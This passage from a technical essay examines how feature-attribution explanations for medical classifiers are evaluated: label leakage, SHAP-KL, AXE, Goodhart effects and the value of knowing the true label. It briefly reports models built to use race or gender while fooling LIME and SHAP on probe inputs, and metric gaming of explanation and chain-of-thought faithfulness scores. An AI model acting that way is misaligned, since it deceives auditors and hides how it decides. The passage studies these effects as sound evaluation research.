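They describe the subsets that such methods return as calibrated to the predicted probability, which is a little too strong. In the two-feature example, showing $x_1$ gives the smallest divergence for every patient, so the ideal distribution-aware explainer also always shows $x_1$. With only $x_1$, the scorer still gives a probability of 80 percent where the full input gives 63 percent. The average divergence is 0.053, the gap between −0.447 and −0.500. Choosing by divergence minimises the average distortion,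 but some distortion is unavoidable when only one feature can be shown.

### SHAP-KL

Finding $e^*$ directly is hard. A small change to a feature's score usually leaves the top $n$ percent as it was, and occasionally swaps one feature for another, so gradient-based training has nothing smooth to follow. Jethani and colleagues instead propose SHAP-KL, which keeps SHAP's procedure and changes what it measures. SHAP values a set of visible features by the probability of a named class. SHAP-KL values a set $s$ by

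$$v_x(s) = -D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{surr}}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{surr}}(y \mid m(x,s))\big).$$

The value is zero if the visible features give the same distribution as the full input, and negative otherwise. A feature's score is its Shapley value, the average change in $v_x$ when the feature joins a set of others. The average runs first over sets of each size, then over the sizes. SHAP-KL estimates all the scores together by fitting one weight per feature:

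$$e_{\text{SHAP-KL}}(x) = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p(s)}\Big[\big(v_x(s) - s^{\top}\phi - v_x(\mathbf{0})\big)^2\Big],$$

where $v_x(\mathbf{0})$ is the value with everything hidden. No class appears in the formula, so nobody has to name one.

A faster version, FastSHAP-KL, trains a network to output the scores in one step. For 2,163 electrocardiograms, SHAP-KL took 144 minutes, while FastSHAP-KL took about a second after 77 minutes of training.

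SHAP-KL only approximates the optimum. It averages over every possible subset, whereas the iAUC uses only the subsets that one ranking produces at successive cut-offs. A method that explains the predicted label can therefore score higher, as some did on the discharge summaries.

It is also unclear whether a reader needs closeness to the full distribution. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) uses the same kind of value function and proves that the scores add up to $D_{\text{KL}}(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y))$, the distance between the full-input distribution and the base rate. This has an odd consequence for patients whose evidence is evenly balanced.

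Suppose half of all patients die, and a patient's notes contain one passage that points to death and another that points equally strongly to survival. Given either passage alone, the model would assign 80 percent probability to the outcome that passage points to. Given both, it would assign 50 percent to each outcome, the same as with no notes, so the scores must add up to zero. The passages play symmetrical roles, so each gets zero, the same as an irrelevant passage. Ordinary SHAP, applied to the probability of death, would give the first passage +0.3 and the second −0.3.

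Jethani and colleagues expect a distribution-aware method to highlight a suitable mix of evidence for and against death in the 52 percent case. The divergence doesn't guarantee this, because hiding both passages preserves the distribution as well as showing both does. A clinician would probably want to read both. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) notes that each value function corresponds to a different question. SHAP-KL identifies the features that reproduce the forecast, which are not always the features that give the reasons on each side.

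### When the target is the classifier's own output

So far, the evaluator has graded the scorer against the true label, which the explainer did not have. If the aim is to explain the model rather than the data, the evaluator grades against the classifier's output. The explainer can query the classifier, so it already has everything the evaluator will use.

Zhou and Shah call a metric *solvable* if an explainer can search directly for the explanation with the best value. Their search on film reviews combined two such metrics, both based on the classifier's probability for a target class, $f(x)$. *Comprehensiveness* is the average drop in this probability as one removes words from the text, most important first. *Sufficiency* is the average amount by which the probability falls short of $f(x)$ as one adds words to an empty text in the same order. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency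 are better.

They then ask why anyone would use LIME or SHAP if the metric measures quality. Some explainers get the best possible score on a metric by construction. Occlusion, for example, scores each word by how much the prediction changes when that word alone is removed, so no method can beat it at finding the single word whose removal is most likely to flip the decision.

One possible answer is that the search is too hard, since the reviews average 19 words, which allows about $10^{17}$ orderings. But a search that kept only one partial ranking at each step, instead of 100, still scored 0.697, ahead of LIME, and took 0.38 seconds where LIME took 4.75. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) had earlier set up a similar search under a limited computing budget.

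The more serious worry is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Zhou and Shah tested for this in three ways:

- They scored the search on metrics it had not optimised. It needed to remove 25.2 percent of the words to flip a decision, the best result of any method (LIME needed 28.1 percent). It did less well on a test of whether each word's score matches its individual effect, with a correlation of 0.438 against 0.527 for LIME.
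- They shuffled the rankings with random noise. If the search had exploited quirks of particular word combinations, its scores should have collapsed. They fell slightly faster than those of other methods on some metrics but stayed competitive.
- They randomised the labels of the reviews, inserted text that revealed the new label, and retrained the classifier, so that it had to rely on the inserted text. When they inserted sentences into reviews of one class only, the search placed 92 percent of the inserted words at the top, against 84 percent for LIME. With insertions in both classes it managed 67 percent, and LIME 72.

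The third test differs from the others because the evaluator knows which words were planted and the explainer doesn't, so no search can optimise the result directly. The search also lost some of its advantage on this test.

Zhou and Shah conclude that optimising the metric is legitimate, and they are clearly right in one respect. A search that uses only the classifier can run again on the next patient. Its score therefore carries over to actual use, unlike the score of a search that uses the true label, which nobody will know when that patient needs an explanation.

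But the explanation is then only as good as the metric, and sufficiency is flawed. It measures the signed gap, $f(x)$ minus the probability given the visible words. Suppose the classifier gives the predicted label a probability of 52 percent from the full notes and 90 percent from the top words alone. The gap is −0.38, which scores better than an exact match because lower is better. An explainer that searches for the best sufficiency is therefore searching for the overstatement in Lemma 3. It could equally well search for a small divergence from the classifier's full output, which would penalise the overstatement.

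Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly raised a classifier's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or its explanations on ordinary test inputs. Both metrics also run the classifier on texts with missing words, and changes in its behaviour there can go unnoticed in normal use. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) adds that a score may be a good proxy for explanation quality among the explainers on which researchers first checked it, but a poor one among later explainers designed to score well.

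Optimising a metric directly usually raises the score. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) reports that training language models on a metric for the faithfulness of written reasoning improved that metric in 29 of 30 settings with one training method and 26 of 30 with another. A gain on the trained metric is therefore weak evidence that the explanations got better.

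Zhou and Shah accept that metrics alone can't settle the matter. They point out that anyone can design a metric that ranks a chosen explainer first, by scoring explanations on how close they are to that explainer's own. They suggest testing whether an explanation makes a measurable difference to a practical task, such as finding a spurious correlation or auditing a model for fairness.

### AXE

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that many metrics make small artificial changes to an input and check whether the explanation predicts the change in the model's output. For any such metric, one can fit the best-scoring explanation at each point. With squared error and Gaussian noise this gives LIME, and with another choice of artificial points it gives SHAP. Rawal and colleagues conclude that such a metric favours explainers built on its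 own assumptions, whereas Zhou and Shah treat a similar observation as a reason to use the optimal explainer.

They propose that a score should be able to respond to changes in the case and in the model, but should not depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike real data. Their method, AXE (short for "ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation"), works as follows:

1. Take the $n$ features that the explanation ranks highest for a case.
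2. Find the $k$ cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Use the model's predictions for these neighbours to guess its prediction for the original case.
4. Repeat for every case and report how often the guess is right.

AXE uses only real cases, so it never queries the model on masked inputs. It also never uses the true label, so the outcome cannot leak into the score.

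Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models built to mislead LIME and SHAP. These models use race or gender to make decisions about real people but behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create, so both methods report a harmless feature as the most important. The researchers wrote explanations naming either the protected feature or a harmless one, and checked which kind each metric ranked higher. AXE ranked the correct explanations higher in all ten comparisons on credit and criminal-justice data. Of two metrics based on artificial changes, one failed to do so in three comparisons and the other in seven.

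In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) present the same experiment in a new setting. A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well but may work differently inside. They argue that a good metric should reward different explanations for models that use different features, and the same explanation for models that treat real cases the same way. A metric that compares every explanation with one fixed "correct" answer fails the first requirement.

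The perfect record came from an easy test, in which each model relied on one feature and each explanation named one feature. Neighbours with the same value for the feature that decides the prediction will nearly always get the same prediction. AXE measures whether features predict the model's output, not whether the model uses them. If two features always had the same value and the model used only one, AXE could not distinguish them.

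An explainer can also exploit this. In the two-feature example, the classifier follows $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but the two features agree for 62 percent of patients. For each of these patients, most patients with the same value of $x_2$ get the same prediction. With enough neighbours, an explainer could get a perfect AXE score at $n = 1$ by naming $x_2$ for these patients and $x_1$ for the rest, even though most of its explanations would name a feature that the classifier never uses.

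AXE also checks only which label the model predicts, not how confident the model is. For the patient with a 52 percent risk of death, an extract scores the same whether the model predicts death for nearly all of its neighbours or for just over half of them.

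## Experiments with medical classifiers

Lemma 1 guarantees only that some label-aware explainer can beat the full input on some data. The experiments that Jethani and colleagues ran on three public clinical datasets appear to be the first direct test of whether SHAP or Grad-CAM does so on data from real patients.

| Dataset | Task | Classifier | What the explainer ranks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
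| PTB-XL (heart traces) | Detect right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction | ResNet, a convolutional network | 125 segments of 0.08 seconds | 2,163 |
| EyePACS (retinal photographs) | Grade diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale | DenseNet121, a convolutional network | 289 squares of 32 × 32 pixels | 2,500 |
| MIMIC-IV (discharge summaries) | Predict readmission within 30 days | BERT, a language model, pre-trained on clinical text | 128 tokens (words or parts of words) | 584 |

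The mix of labels differs considerably across the three datasets. Only 7.75 percent of the heart traces show the fault. About 6.5 percent of the hospital records were readmissions, but the researchers dropped most of the other cases so that half of the remaining 5,926 summaries belonged to readmitted patients. For the photographs, they balanced the five grades in the test set but not in the training set, where 73.5 percent of the eyes were normal and 2 percent had the most severe grade. This difference between the training and test sets affects how the retinal results should be interpreted.

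The experiments compared ten attribution methods. Seven explain a named class: LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, SHAP-S and FastSHAP. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient of the class probability along a path from a reference input to the real one, and SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the input. SHAP-S is SHAP with a surrogate model in place of the classifier, and FastSHAP trains a network to produce the same values in one step. The other three, SHAP-KL, FastSHAP-KL and REAL-X, are distribution-aware and don't need a named class. Only eight methods were run on the discharge summaries, because Grad-CAM works only on convolutional networks and REAL-X failed to train on the summaries at any of five settings.

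For each dataset, a single surrogate scored every method. The methods include SHAP-S and SHAP-KL, which differ only in whether they value a subset by one class or by the whole distribution, and FastSHAP and FastSHAP-KL, which differ in the same way.

### Explaining the true label

In the first experiment, the seven class-dependent methods received the true label as the class to explain. On all three datasets, many of these methods scored higher with some of the features than the surrogate did with all of them. Lemma 1 allows this result, but Lemma 2 rules it out for an explainer without the label.

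The matched pairs give the clearest comparison. SHAP-S and FastSHAP, which used the true label, rose above the full-input score. Their counterparts SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, which did not use it, generally stayed at or below that score. The exceptions were FastSHAP-KL on the photographs and SHAP-KL on the discharge summaries, which rose slightly above it.

Jethani and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small photographs of everyday things in ten classes. They trained a classifier on 50,000 of them and explained 5,000 held-out images with SHAP-S and SHAP-KL. SHAP-S with the true label again exceeded the full-input score, so the effect isn't limited to medical data. SHAP-KL never exceeded it.

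All of these results are plotted as curves. The study has no table of how far each method rose above the line and no confidence intervals for the excess. We therefore have good evidence that the excess occurred, but much less evidence of how large it is for any particular method.

### Could the surrogate be at fault?

Errors in the surrogate could also produce an excess, for instance if it is overconfident on complete inputs. Suppose the surrogate reads a whole summary and gives its favoured label 95 percent, but is right only 80 percent of the time. Its log score is −0.640. If hiding half the words lowers its confidence to 80 percent and leaves its favoured label unchanged, the score rises to −0.500 without any use of the true label. Jethani and colleagues checked the surrogates using the area under the ROC curve, which would not detect this because it depends only on how a model ranks the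 cases, not on whether its probabilities are right.

Lemma 2 also assumes that the ideal scorer's probabilities match the population the test cases come from, which is a problem for the retinal photographs. A surrogate trained mostly on normal eyes will give severe disease too little probability in a test set where every grade is equally common, and Jethani and colleagues describe no correction for this. Because four-fifths of the test eyes are diseased, an explainer could then improve its score by hiding signs of health in every photograph, without identifying which eyes are diseased. Whether FastSHAP-KL did this is unknown, but it could explain the method's small excess on this dataset.

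Jethani and colleagues judge the size of the surrogate error by how far SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL rose above the line. The class-dependent methods rose further, so the researchers conclude that leakage is the main cause of those methods' rise.

The inference is reasonable, but the label-free excess is a floor for the error and not a measurement of it. Let $L_n$ be the score an ideal surrogate would give when $n$ percent of the features are visible, and let $\epsilon_n$ be the amount by which the real surrogate's score differs from it. Then

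$$\text{measured excess} = (L_n - L_{100}) + (\epsilon_n - \epsilon_{100}).$$

By Lemma 2, the first bracket is zero or negative for a label-free explainer. The error in the second bracket must therefore be at least as large as the excess we see, and could be larger. If SHAP-KL rises 0.01 above the line while its extracts really lose 0.03, the error is 0.04. A label-aware method that rose 0.04 above the line, with the same error, would then be exactly level with the true ceiling. (These numbers are invented.)

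However, the label-aware methods may not have the same error. SHAP-S with the true label selects features that raise the surrogate's probability for that label, so it tends to find subsets on which the surrogate errs in the label's favour. This part of its excess is strictly surrogate error, but a prospective evaluation would also remove it, because an explainer can only select errors that favour the label if it has access to the label.

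A more direct measurement would be to run SHAP-S twice on the same cases, once with the true label and once with the predicted label, and subtract the two scores. Errors on the complete input would cancel, though errors on the different subsets would not. Jethani and colleagues ran both versions, but they report the true-label results as curves and the predicted-label results as areas under curves, so readers can't do the subtraction. Their code and all the datasets are public, but nobody appears to have published an independent replication since 2023.

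Taken together, I would put more weight on the direction of the result than on its size.

 The matched pairs and the CIFAR-10 check both point to leakage, while the published curves leave its share of the excess open.

### Explaining the predicted label

In the second experiment, the class-dependent methods explained the classifier's predicted label, which makes the evaluation prospective. The table gives each method's iAUC with its 95 percent confidence interval.

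| Method | Heart traces | Retinal photographs | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distribution-aware** | | | |
| REAL-X | −0.068 (−0.075 to −0.064) | −1.879 (−1.897 to −1.855) | |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 (−0.080 to −0.066) | −1.596 (−1.619 to −1.578) | −0.618 (−0.623 to −0.613) |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 (−0.081 to −0.071) | −1.400 (−1.419 to −1.386) | −0.634 (−0.638 to −0.631) |
| **Explaining the predicted label** | | | |
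| Grad-CAM | −0.069 (−0.076 to −0.064) | −1.988 (−2.018 to −1.962) | |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 (−0.097 to −0.082) | −1.851 (−1.879 to −1.825) | −0.627 (−0.632 to −0.623) |
| LIME | −0.095 (−0.103 to −0.087) | −1.594 (−1.609 to −1.571) | −0.614 (−0.620 to −0.609) |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 (−0.105 to −0.085) | −1.623 (−1.650 to −1.597) | −0.614 (−0.618 to −0.607) |
| SHAP | −0.097 (−0.106 to −0.089) | −1.598 (−1.612 to −1.565) | −0.615 (−0.621 to −0.608) |
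| Integrated Gradients | −0.128 (−0.141 to −0.117) | −1.443 (−1.461 to −1.422) | −0.635 (−0.638 to −0.632) |
| SmoothGrad | −0.130 (−0.143 to −0.120) | −1.718 (−1.742 to −1.695) | −0.634 (−0.637 to −0.631) |

On the heart traces, REAL-X and Grad-CAM are practically tied for first. On the photographs, FastSHAP-KL leads Integrated Gradients, and their intervals come close but don't overlap. On the discharge summaries, LIME and SHAP-S come first, but SHAP-KL's interval overlaps with theirs. All the methods were tested on the same cases, so a paired comparison might distinguish some methods whose intervals overlap.

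Distribution-aware methods averaged better on the first two datasets and slightly worse on the third, but this doesn't show that they are better in general. REAL-X came first on the heart traces and second to last on the photographs. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL estimate the same Shapley values, yet their scores on the photographs differ by 0.196, while those of SHAP-KL, LIME and SHAP are within 0.004 of one another. How well a method does its calculation can evidently matter more than whether it considers one class or all of them. Jethani and colleagues say it is unclear which kind to prefer once the predicted label replaces the true one.

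The results for the matched pairs are also mixed. SHAP-KL clearly beat SHAP-S on the heart traces, but their intervals overlapped on the other clinical datasets. FastSHAP-KL beat FastSHAP on the heart traces, beat it by a wide margin on the photographs, and did slightly worse on the summaries. On CIFAR-10, SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and SHAP-S scored −1.461. This gap is large, but the scores have no intervals.

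A scorer that ignored the input would get about −0.693 on the discharge summaries. All eight methods lie between −0.635 and −0.614, so the choice of method makes little difference. On the photographs, a scorer that gave every grade 20 percent would get −1.609, which is better than five of the ten methods. The surrogate does worse than this because it starts from the wrong grade frequencies. If it learned the training frequencies, its score with nothing visible would be about −2.49. The retinal iAUC therefore partly measures how quickly an explanation moves the surrogate's prediction away from "normal".

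### Scores that differ between classes

An average can also hide differences between the classes. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* using artificial signals in which they knew the location of the informative part. Each signal had 150 time points of random noise, with a pattern such as a pulse or a wave added at a random position. In four of the eight datasets, class 1 had a stronger pattern than class 0, and in the other four it had a longer one.

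They trained two kinds of network on each dataset, explained the predictions with three attribution methods, and scored the explanations in two ways. The localisation score measured how well the highest attributions matched the known position of the pattern. For the degradation score, they replaced time points with zeros or noise and compared the classifier's confidence after replacing the least important points with its confidence after replacing the most important ones.

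Localisation and degradation scores often differed on which class had the better explanations. Localisation scores were better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while degradation scores were better for class 0 in six. For one network and a wave that was stronger in class 1, an occlusion method had a localisation score of 0.681 for class 1 and 0.308 for class 0. When zeros replaced the removed points, its degradation score was 0.231 for class 1 and 0.561 for class 0. The correlation between the two scores was weak, ranging from −0.18 to 0.291 across datasets and classes.

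This effect is different from label leakage, although the term "class-dependent" appears in both literatures. Baer and colleagues explained the predicted label, so the true label could not enter the explanations. The scores differed between classes because the classes contained different signals. Label leakage can occur without such a difference. In the two-feature example, readmitted and non-readmitted patients are mirror images, so a label-aware explainer gets the same inflated score for both classes, and comparing scores by class would not reveal the leakage.

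The finding is still relevant to the clinical results because more than 92 percent of the heart traces don't show the fault. The averages in the table therefore mostly reflect explanations for healthy conduction, and a method could rank near the top even if it explained the faulty traces poorly.

The localisation score may also underrate good explanations. It is based on the assumption that a good explanation covers the whole pattern, but a network may need only the pattern's edges. For signals that jump to a new level, the attributions seemed to concentrate on the points of change, and both scores were low.

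### How people respond to one-sided explanations

Jethani and colleagues use the surrogate in place of a human reader and leave the effect of miscalibrated explanations on human decisions to later research. No user study appears to have compared highlights chosen with the true label to highlights chosen without it. The closest evidence is about explanations of the predicted label.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) includes a pilot study in which crowdworkers judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, with help from a simple classifier. One group of 50 workers saw only the classifier's prediction and confidence. A second group also saw highlights on the words that most supported the predicted label, and a third saw highlights for both labels in different colours.

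One-sided highlights led to better overall performance than two-sided ones. Compared with showing confidence alone, they helped slightly when the classifier was right and did harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if selected evidence makes the predicted label look more convincing. One-sided highlights can still raise average performance when the classifier is usually right, because people then have more chances to gain from trusting it than to lose. But the pilot found that explanations in general increased reliance on wrong recommendations, so the harm may not come from one-sidedness in particular.

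The full input is also a less reliable ceiling when the readers are human. Lemma 2 compares an explanation with an *ideal* scorer that sees everything, but a tired clinician reading a long set of notes will miss things. Highlights made without the label could help the clinician do better than with the unmarked notes by drawing attention to the right passage. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which re-analyses two earlier user studies, attributes most of the potential value of explanations to helping people use information already in the text. It estimates that this could raise accuracy by roughly 10 percent in one study and 15 percent in the other, compared with having only the AI's prediction. So if people do better with an explanation than with the full input, that is not enough to show leakage.

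*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how much people learn from highlights by asking 200 participants to predict a simulated AI's decisions from time series with a highlighted region. The AI's answer depended on whether a peak or a valley had been added to the series. The highlight marked where the peak or valley was, but its position didn't indicate which answer the AI gave.

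With perfectly placed highlights, participants were right 69 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some did very well and others stayed near chance, and only 14 of the 51 people in this group could name the pattern the AI used. When the researchers shifted the highlights to cover only 70 percent of the correct region, average accuracy fell to 54.4 percent. At 85 percent coverage, accuracy was 62.5 percent, too close to the result for perfect highlights to determine whether the smaller shift did any harm. The study tested misplaced rather than one-sided evidence, but it suggests that a surrogate trained on many thousands of masked inputs may get far more information from an explanation than a person would.

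Clinicians may respond differently from crowdworkers. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 clinical participants judged whether an AI's suggested findings on chest X-rays were correct, with heatmaps or written explanations to help them. The written explanations led them to rely on the AI too much. However, the study compared explanation formats, so it doesn't show whether presenting the evidence against a finding would have helped.

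## When the two evaluations agree and when they differ

How much an explainer can gain from knowing the true label depends on how uncertain the label is and what the explainer is allowed to show. No published source appears to compare the two evaluations in general, so we derive the comparison here from the definitions.

Take a fixed scorer, such as a surrogate model, whose answer depends only on the extract and not on who chose it. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the collection of subsets the explainer may show, for example every choice of 13 words out of 128. Let $q(y \mid x_s)$ be the probability the scorer gives label $y$ after seeing subset $s$ of input $x$. A prospective explainer must settle on one subset per input before anyone knows the label, so its best possible log score is

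$$P = \mathbb{E}_{F(x)}\Big[\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \sum_y F(y \mid x)\, \log q(y \mid x_s)\Big].$$

A retrospective explainer can choose a different subset for each label, and its best score is

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{F(x)}\Big[\sum_y F(y \mid x)\, \max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \log q(y \mid x_s)\Big].$$

The formulas differ only in where the maximum appears. $R$ can't be lower than $P$, because a retrospective explainer could always ignore the label and give the same explanation as the prospective explainer.

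In the two-feature example, where the explainer may show only one feature, $R$ is −0.301 and $P$ is −0.500, a gap of 0.20. The gap comes from the patients for whom knowing the label makes the explainer switch from $x_1$ to $x_2$.

| | Share of cases | How often the label changes the choice | Gain when it does | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features agree | 62% | 10% | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Features conflict | 38% | 37% | 1.25 | 0.46 |

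Patients whose features conflict account for almost nine-tenths of the gap. When the features agree and $x_1$ is misleading, $x_2$ is misleading too, so switching from one to the other gains little.

### The value of knowing the label

Decision theory calls this kind of difference the *expected value of perfect information*. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, define it as the expected benefit of deciding with everything known, minus the expected benefit of the best decision under current knowledge. If $\text{NB}_a(\theta)$ is the net benefit of action $a$ when the unknown facts are $\theta$, it equals

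$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max_a \text{NB}_a(\theta)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\text{NB}_a(\theta)\big].$$

Their example is a policy to halve air pollution from transport. The model's estimate is that it would prevent an expected 375 or so strokes a year. The policymaker will adopt it only if the expected number is above 500, so on current knowledge they would not. Learning the true number would help only if it were above 500. If it were 620, the policymaker would adopt the policy and gain 120 prevented strokes above the threshold. If it were 400, the decision would stay the same and the information would have no value.

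For an explainer, the action is the choice of subset, the unknown fact is the true label, and the benefit is the logarithm of the probability the scorer gives that label. $R - P$ is then the expected value of perfect information about the label, averaged over inputs. This formula is risk-neutral, meaning that a gain of a given size counts equally wherever it occurs. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites Schlaifer (1959) for this version and notes that other definitions exist for decision-makers who care about risk. The risk-neutral version fits here because the log score is a plain average.

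Jackson and colleagues point out that partial information can't be worth more than perfect information. So if some information about the outcome leaks into the records, the best attainable score can rise by at most $R - P$. In the earlier example, where one record in five includes the outcome, the score rose from −0.500 to −0.460, which is a fifth of $R - P$.

The analogy fails because a policymaker who learns the true number of strokes can make a better decision, whereas giving an explainer the label only improves its score.

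### When the gap is zero

Information helps only if it would change the decision. Knowing the label therefore doesn't help the best explainer if, for every input, the same subset is best for every label that could occur.

The two evaluations agree when the input determines the label. Each input then has only one possible label, so both explainers maximise the same quantity. This also holds for explanations of a classifier if the evaluator grades the scorer against the predicted label, because the classifier computes that label from the input.

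In practice, the two evaluations agree only if the explainer can also work out the label from the input. A person can name the object in most CIFAR-10 photographs, so the input nearly determines the label, and the gap between ideal explainers should be small. SHAP-S's score still rose above the full-input score when Jethani and colleagues gave it the true label. SHAP-S depends on a trained model that makes mistakes, and when the model misclassifies a photograph, the true label adds information that the model failed to extract from the image.

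The gap is also zero when the explainer has only one subset to choose from. This happens at both ends of every inclusion curve, where the explainer must show either nothing or everything.

The remaining possibility is that the explainer has a choice and the input leaves the label open, but the same subset is best whatever the label is. With two labels, this requires every allowed subset to give the same probabilities. Suppose subset $s^*$ is best for both "readmitted" and "not readmitted". Any other subset then gives each label at most the probability that $s^*$ gives it. Since each subset's two probabilities add up to one, neither can be lower without the other being higher, so both must equal those from $s^*$. The same argument works for any number of labels, as long as the input rules none of them out.

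If the input does rule out a label, the same subset can be best for all the others. Suppose the possible outcomes are readmission, no readmission and death before discharge, and the patient went home, according to the summary. Given an extract without "home", the scorer might assign the three outcomes 30, 60 and 10 percent. Showing the word removes the 10 percent for death and raises the other two. If no other word the explainer may show changes the probabilities, "home" is the best choice whether or not the patient is readmitted.

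Few prediction tasks with uncertain outcomes will meet any of these conditions exactly, so the gap will usually be positive. Its size also depends on which subsets the explainer is allowed to show. If the explainer in the two-feature example may show neither feature, either one, or both, the best prospective choice is always to show both, which scores −0.447. The best retrospective score rises to −0.202, so the gap grows from 0.20 to about 0.25. When both features are misleading, a label-aware explainer does best by showing nothing, which leaves the scorer's prediction at 50 percent.

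### Methods that do not use what they are given

$R$ and $P$ describe the best possible explainers, but an actual method may gain nothing from the label. REAL-X, for example, does not take a class as input, so its explanations are the same in both evaluations.

SHAP can also lose its dependence on the label if the evaluator selects words differently. With two labels, naming the other class only reverses the signs of the weights, so an evaluator who keeps the words with the largest absolute weights, rather than the highest signed weights, gets the same extract for both classes. Whether the attribution scores leak the label therefore depends on the rule for selecting words. With three or more labels, the extracts can differ even under the absolute-weight rule, because naming another class can change the sizes of the weights as well as their signs.

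### The same method with the true and the predicted label

The comparison suggested earlier for SHAP-S, with the true label $y$ in one run and the predicted label $\hat{y}$ in the other, works for any method that explains a named class. Write $\ell(c)$ for the logarithm of the probability that the scorer gives the *true* label after reading the explanation of class $c$. Wherever the classifier is right, the two labels are the same, so the two explanations are too. The average difference in score therefore comes entirely from the classifier's errors:

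$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y) - \ell(\hat{y})\big] = \Pr(\hat{y} \neq y)\ \times\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y) - \ell(\hat{y}) \mid \hat{y} \neq y\big].$$

The gap is the error rate multiplied by the average difference on errors. (SHAP and LIME sample masks at random, so the two runs have to use the same random seed.) This is what it looks like in the two-feature example, for the explainer that shows whichever feature makes the named label look more probable:

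| | Share of cases | Full input | Explaining the true label | Explaining the predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 80% | −0.209 | −0.223 | −0.223 |
| Classifier wrong | 20% | −1.400 | −0.611 | −1.609 |
| **All cases** | 100% | −0.447 | −0.301 | −0.500 |

The whole gap of 0.20 comes from the 20 percent of patients the classifier gets wrong, for whom the average difference is 1.00.

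Evaluators should report scores separately for correct and incorrect predictions, so readers can see which group produced a high average. This takes almost no extra work, because evaluators already have the true and predicted labels for every test case. The scores for correct predictions also serve as a check, because any difference between the two evaluations on those cases must come from randomness or a bug.

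The choice of label can matter even when the classifier is accurate. Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier is wrong in 2 percent of cases, and that in those cases the true label has a probability of 1 percent given the highlights for the predicted label and 50 percent given the highlights for the true label. The log score then differs by 3.9 on each error, which changes the average over all cases by 0.08. That is more than the gap of 0.062 between the best and worst of the ten methods on the heart traces when the class-dependent ones explained the predicted label. If the evaluation counted correct answers instead of averaging logarithms, the score would change by at most 2 percentage points.

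The full-input score is an upper bound over all cases together, but not within each row of such a table. Sorting cases by whether the classifier was right uses the true label, so Lemma 2 doesn't apply within each group. An extract that makes the predicted label look more likely than the full input does will score higher than the full input where the classifier is right and lower where it is wrong. So a score above the full-input score on correctly classified cases isn't evidence of label leakage.

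Dropping the misclassified cases does not help either, because it removes every case in which the retrospective and prospective scores of a class-dependent method could differ. The scores would then agree perfectly, but readers would learn nothing about how the explanations behave when the classifier is wrong, which is when a misleading explanation can do the most damage.

### Rankings can change

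Knowing the true label raises some methods' scores more than others, depending on how strongly each method responds to the class it is given. Retrospective scores can therefore rank the methods in the wrong order.

We can compare three explainers in the two-feature example. The first always shows $x_1$. The second shows whichever feature makes the named label look more probable. The third uses a cruder rule and shows $x_2$ if $x_2$ supports the named label, and $x_1$ otherwise.

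| Explainer | Explaining the true label | Explaining the predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| Always shows $x_1$ | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| Shows the feature that favours the named label more | −0.301 | −0.500 |
| Shows $x_2$ if it supports the named label, otherwise $x_1$ | −0.400 | −0.551 |

In the retrospective evaluation, always showing $x_1$ comes last by a wide margin. But when the method that scores highest there is given the predicted label instead of the true one, it also shows $x_1$ for every patient. A hospital that chose this method would be no worse off, but the method's advantage of 0.20 would disappear as soon as it was in use.

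Retrospective evaluation is more misleading for the cruder rule, which beats "always show $x_1$" by 0.10 when it has the true label but loses to it by 0.05 when it has the predicted one. Having the true label makes the rule do worse on the 6 percent of patients for whom both features are misleading. For them it shows $x_1$, which leaves the correct answer at 0.2, whereas with the predicted label it would show $x_2$ and leave the correct answer at 0.3. The rule still gains overall from the true label because it does much better on the 14 percent for whom only $x_2$ is right.

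The CIFAR-10 results of Jethani and colleagues may contain a real instance of such a reversal. With the true label, SHAP-S rose above the full-input score, which SHAP-KL never did, but with the predicted label, SHAP-S had a much lower iAUC than SHAP-KL. This doesn't prove a reversal, because they don't report the area under the SHAP-S curve with the true label, and one curve can be higher than another in places and still have less area under it.

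Developers face the same problem when they tune a single method. Jethani and colleagues, for instance, tried between 512 and 8,192 random masks for LIME and SHAP and kept the number that scored best on a separate validation set. If the explainer has the true label during tuning, the developer may choose the setting that best exploits the label. A prospective test at the end can show that this was a poor choice, but it can't correct it.

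### When the label belongs to the question

Users can ask some questions only once they know the outcome, and in others they name a class in advance. For such questions, an explainer that uses the label is doing what the user asked, but a high log score still isn't evidence that its explanations would help predict new cases.

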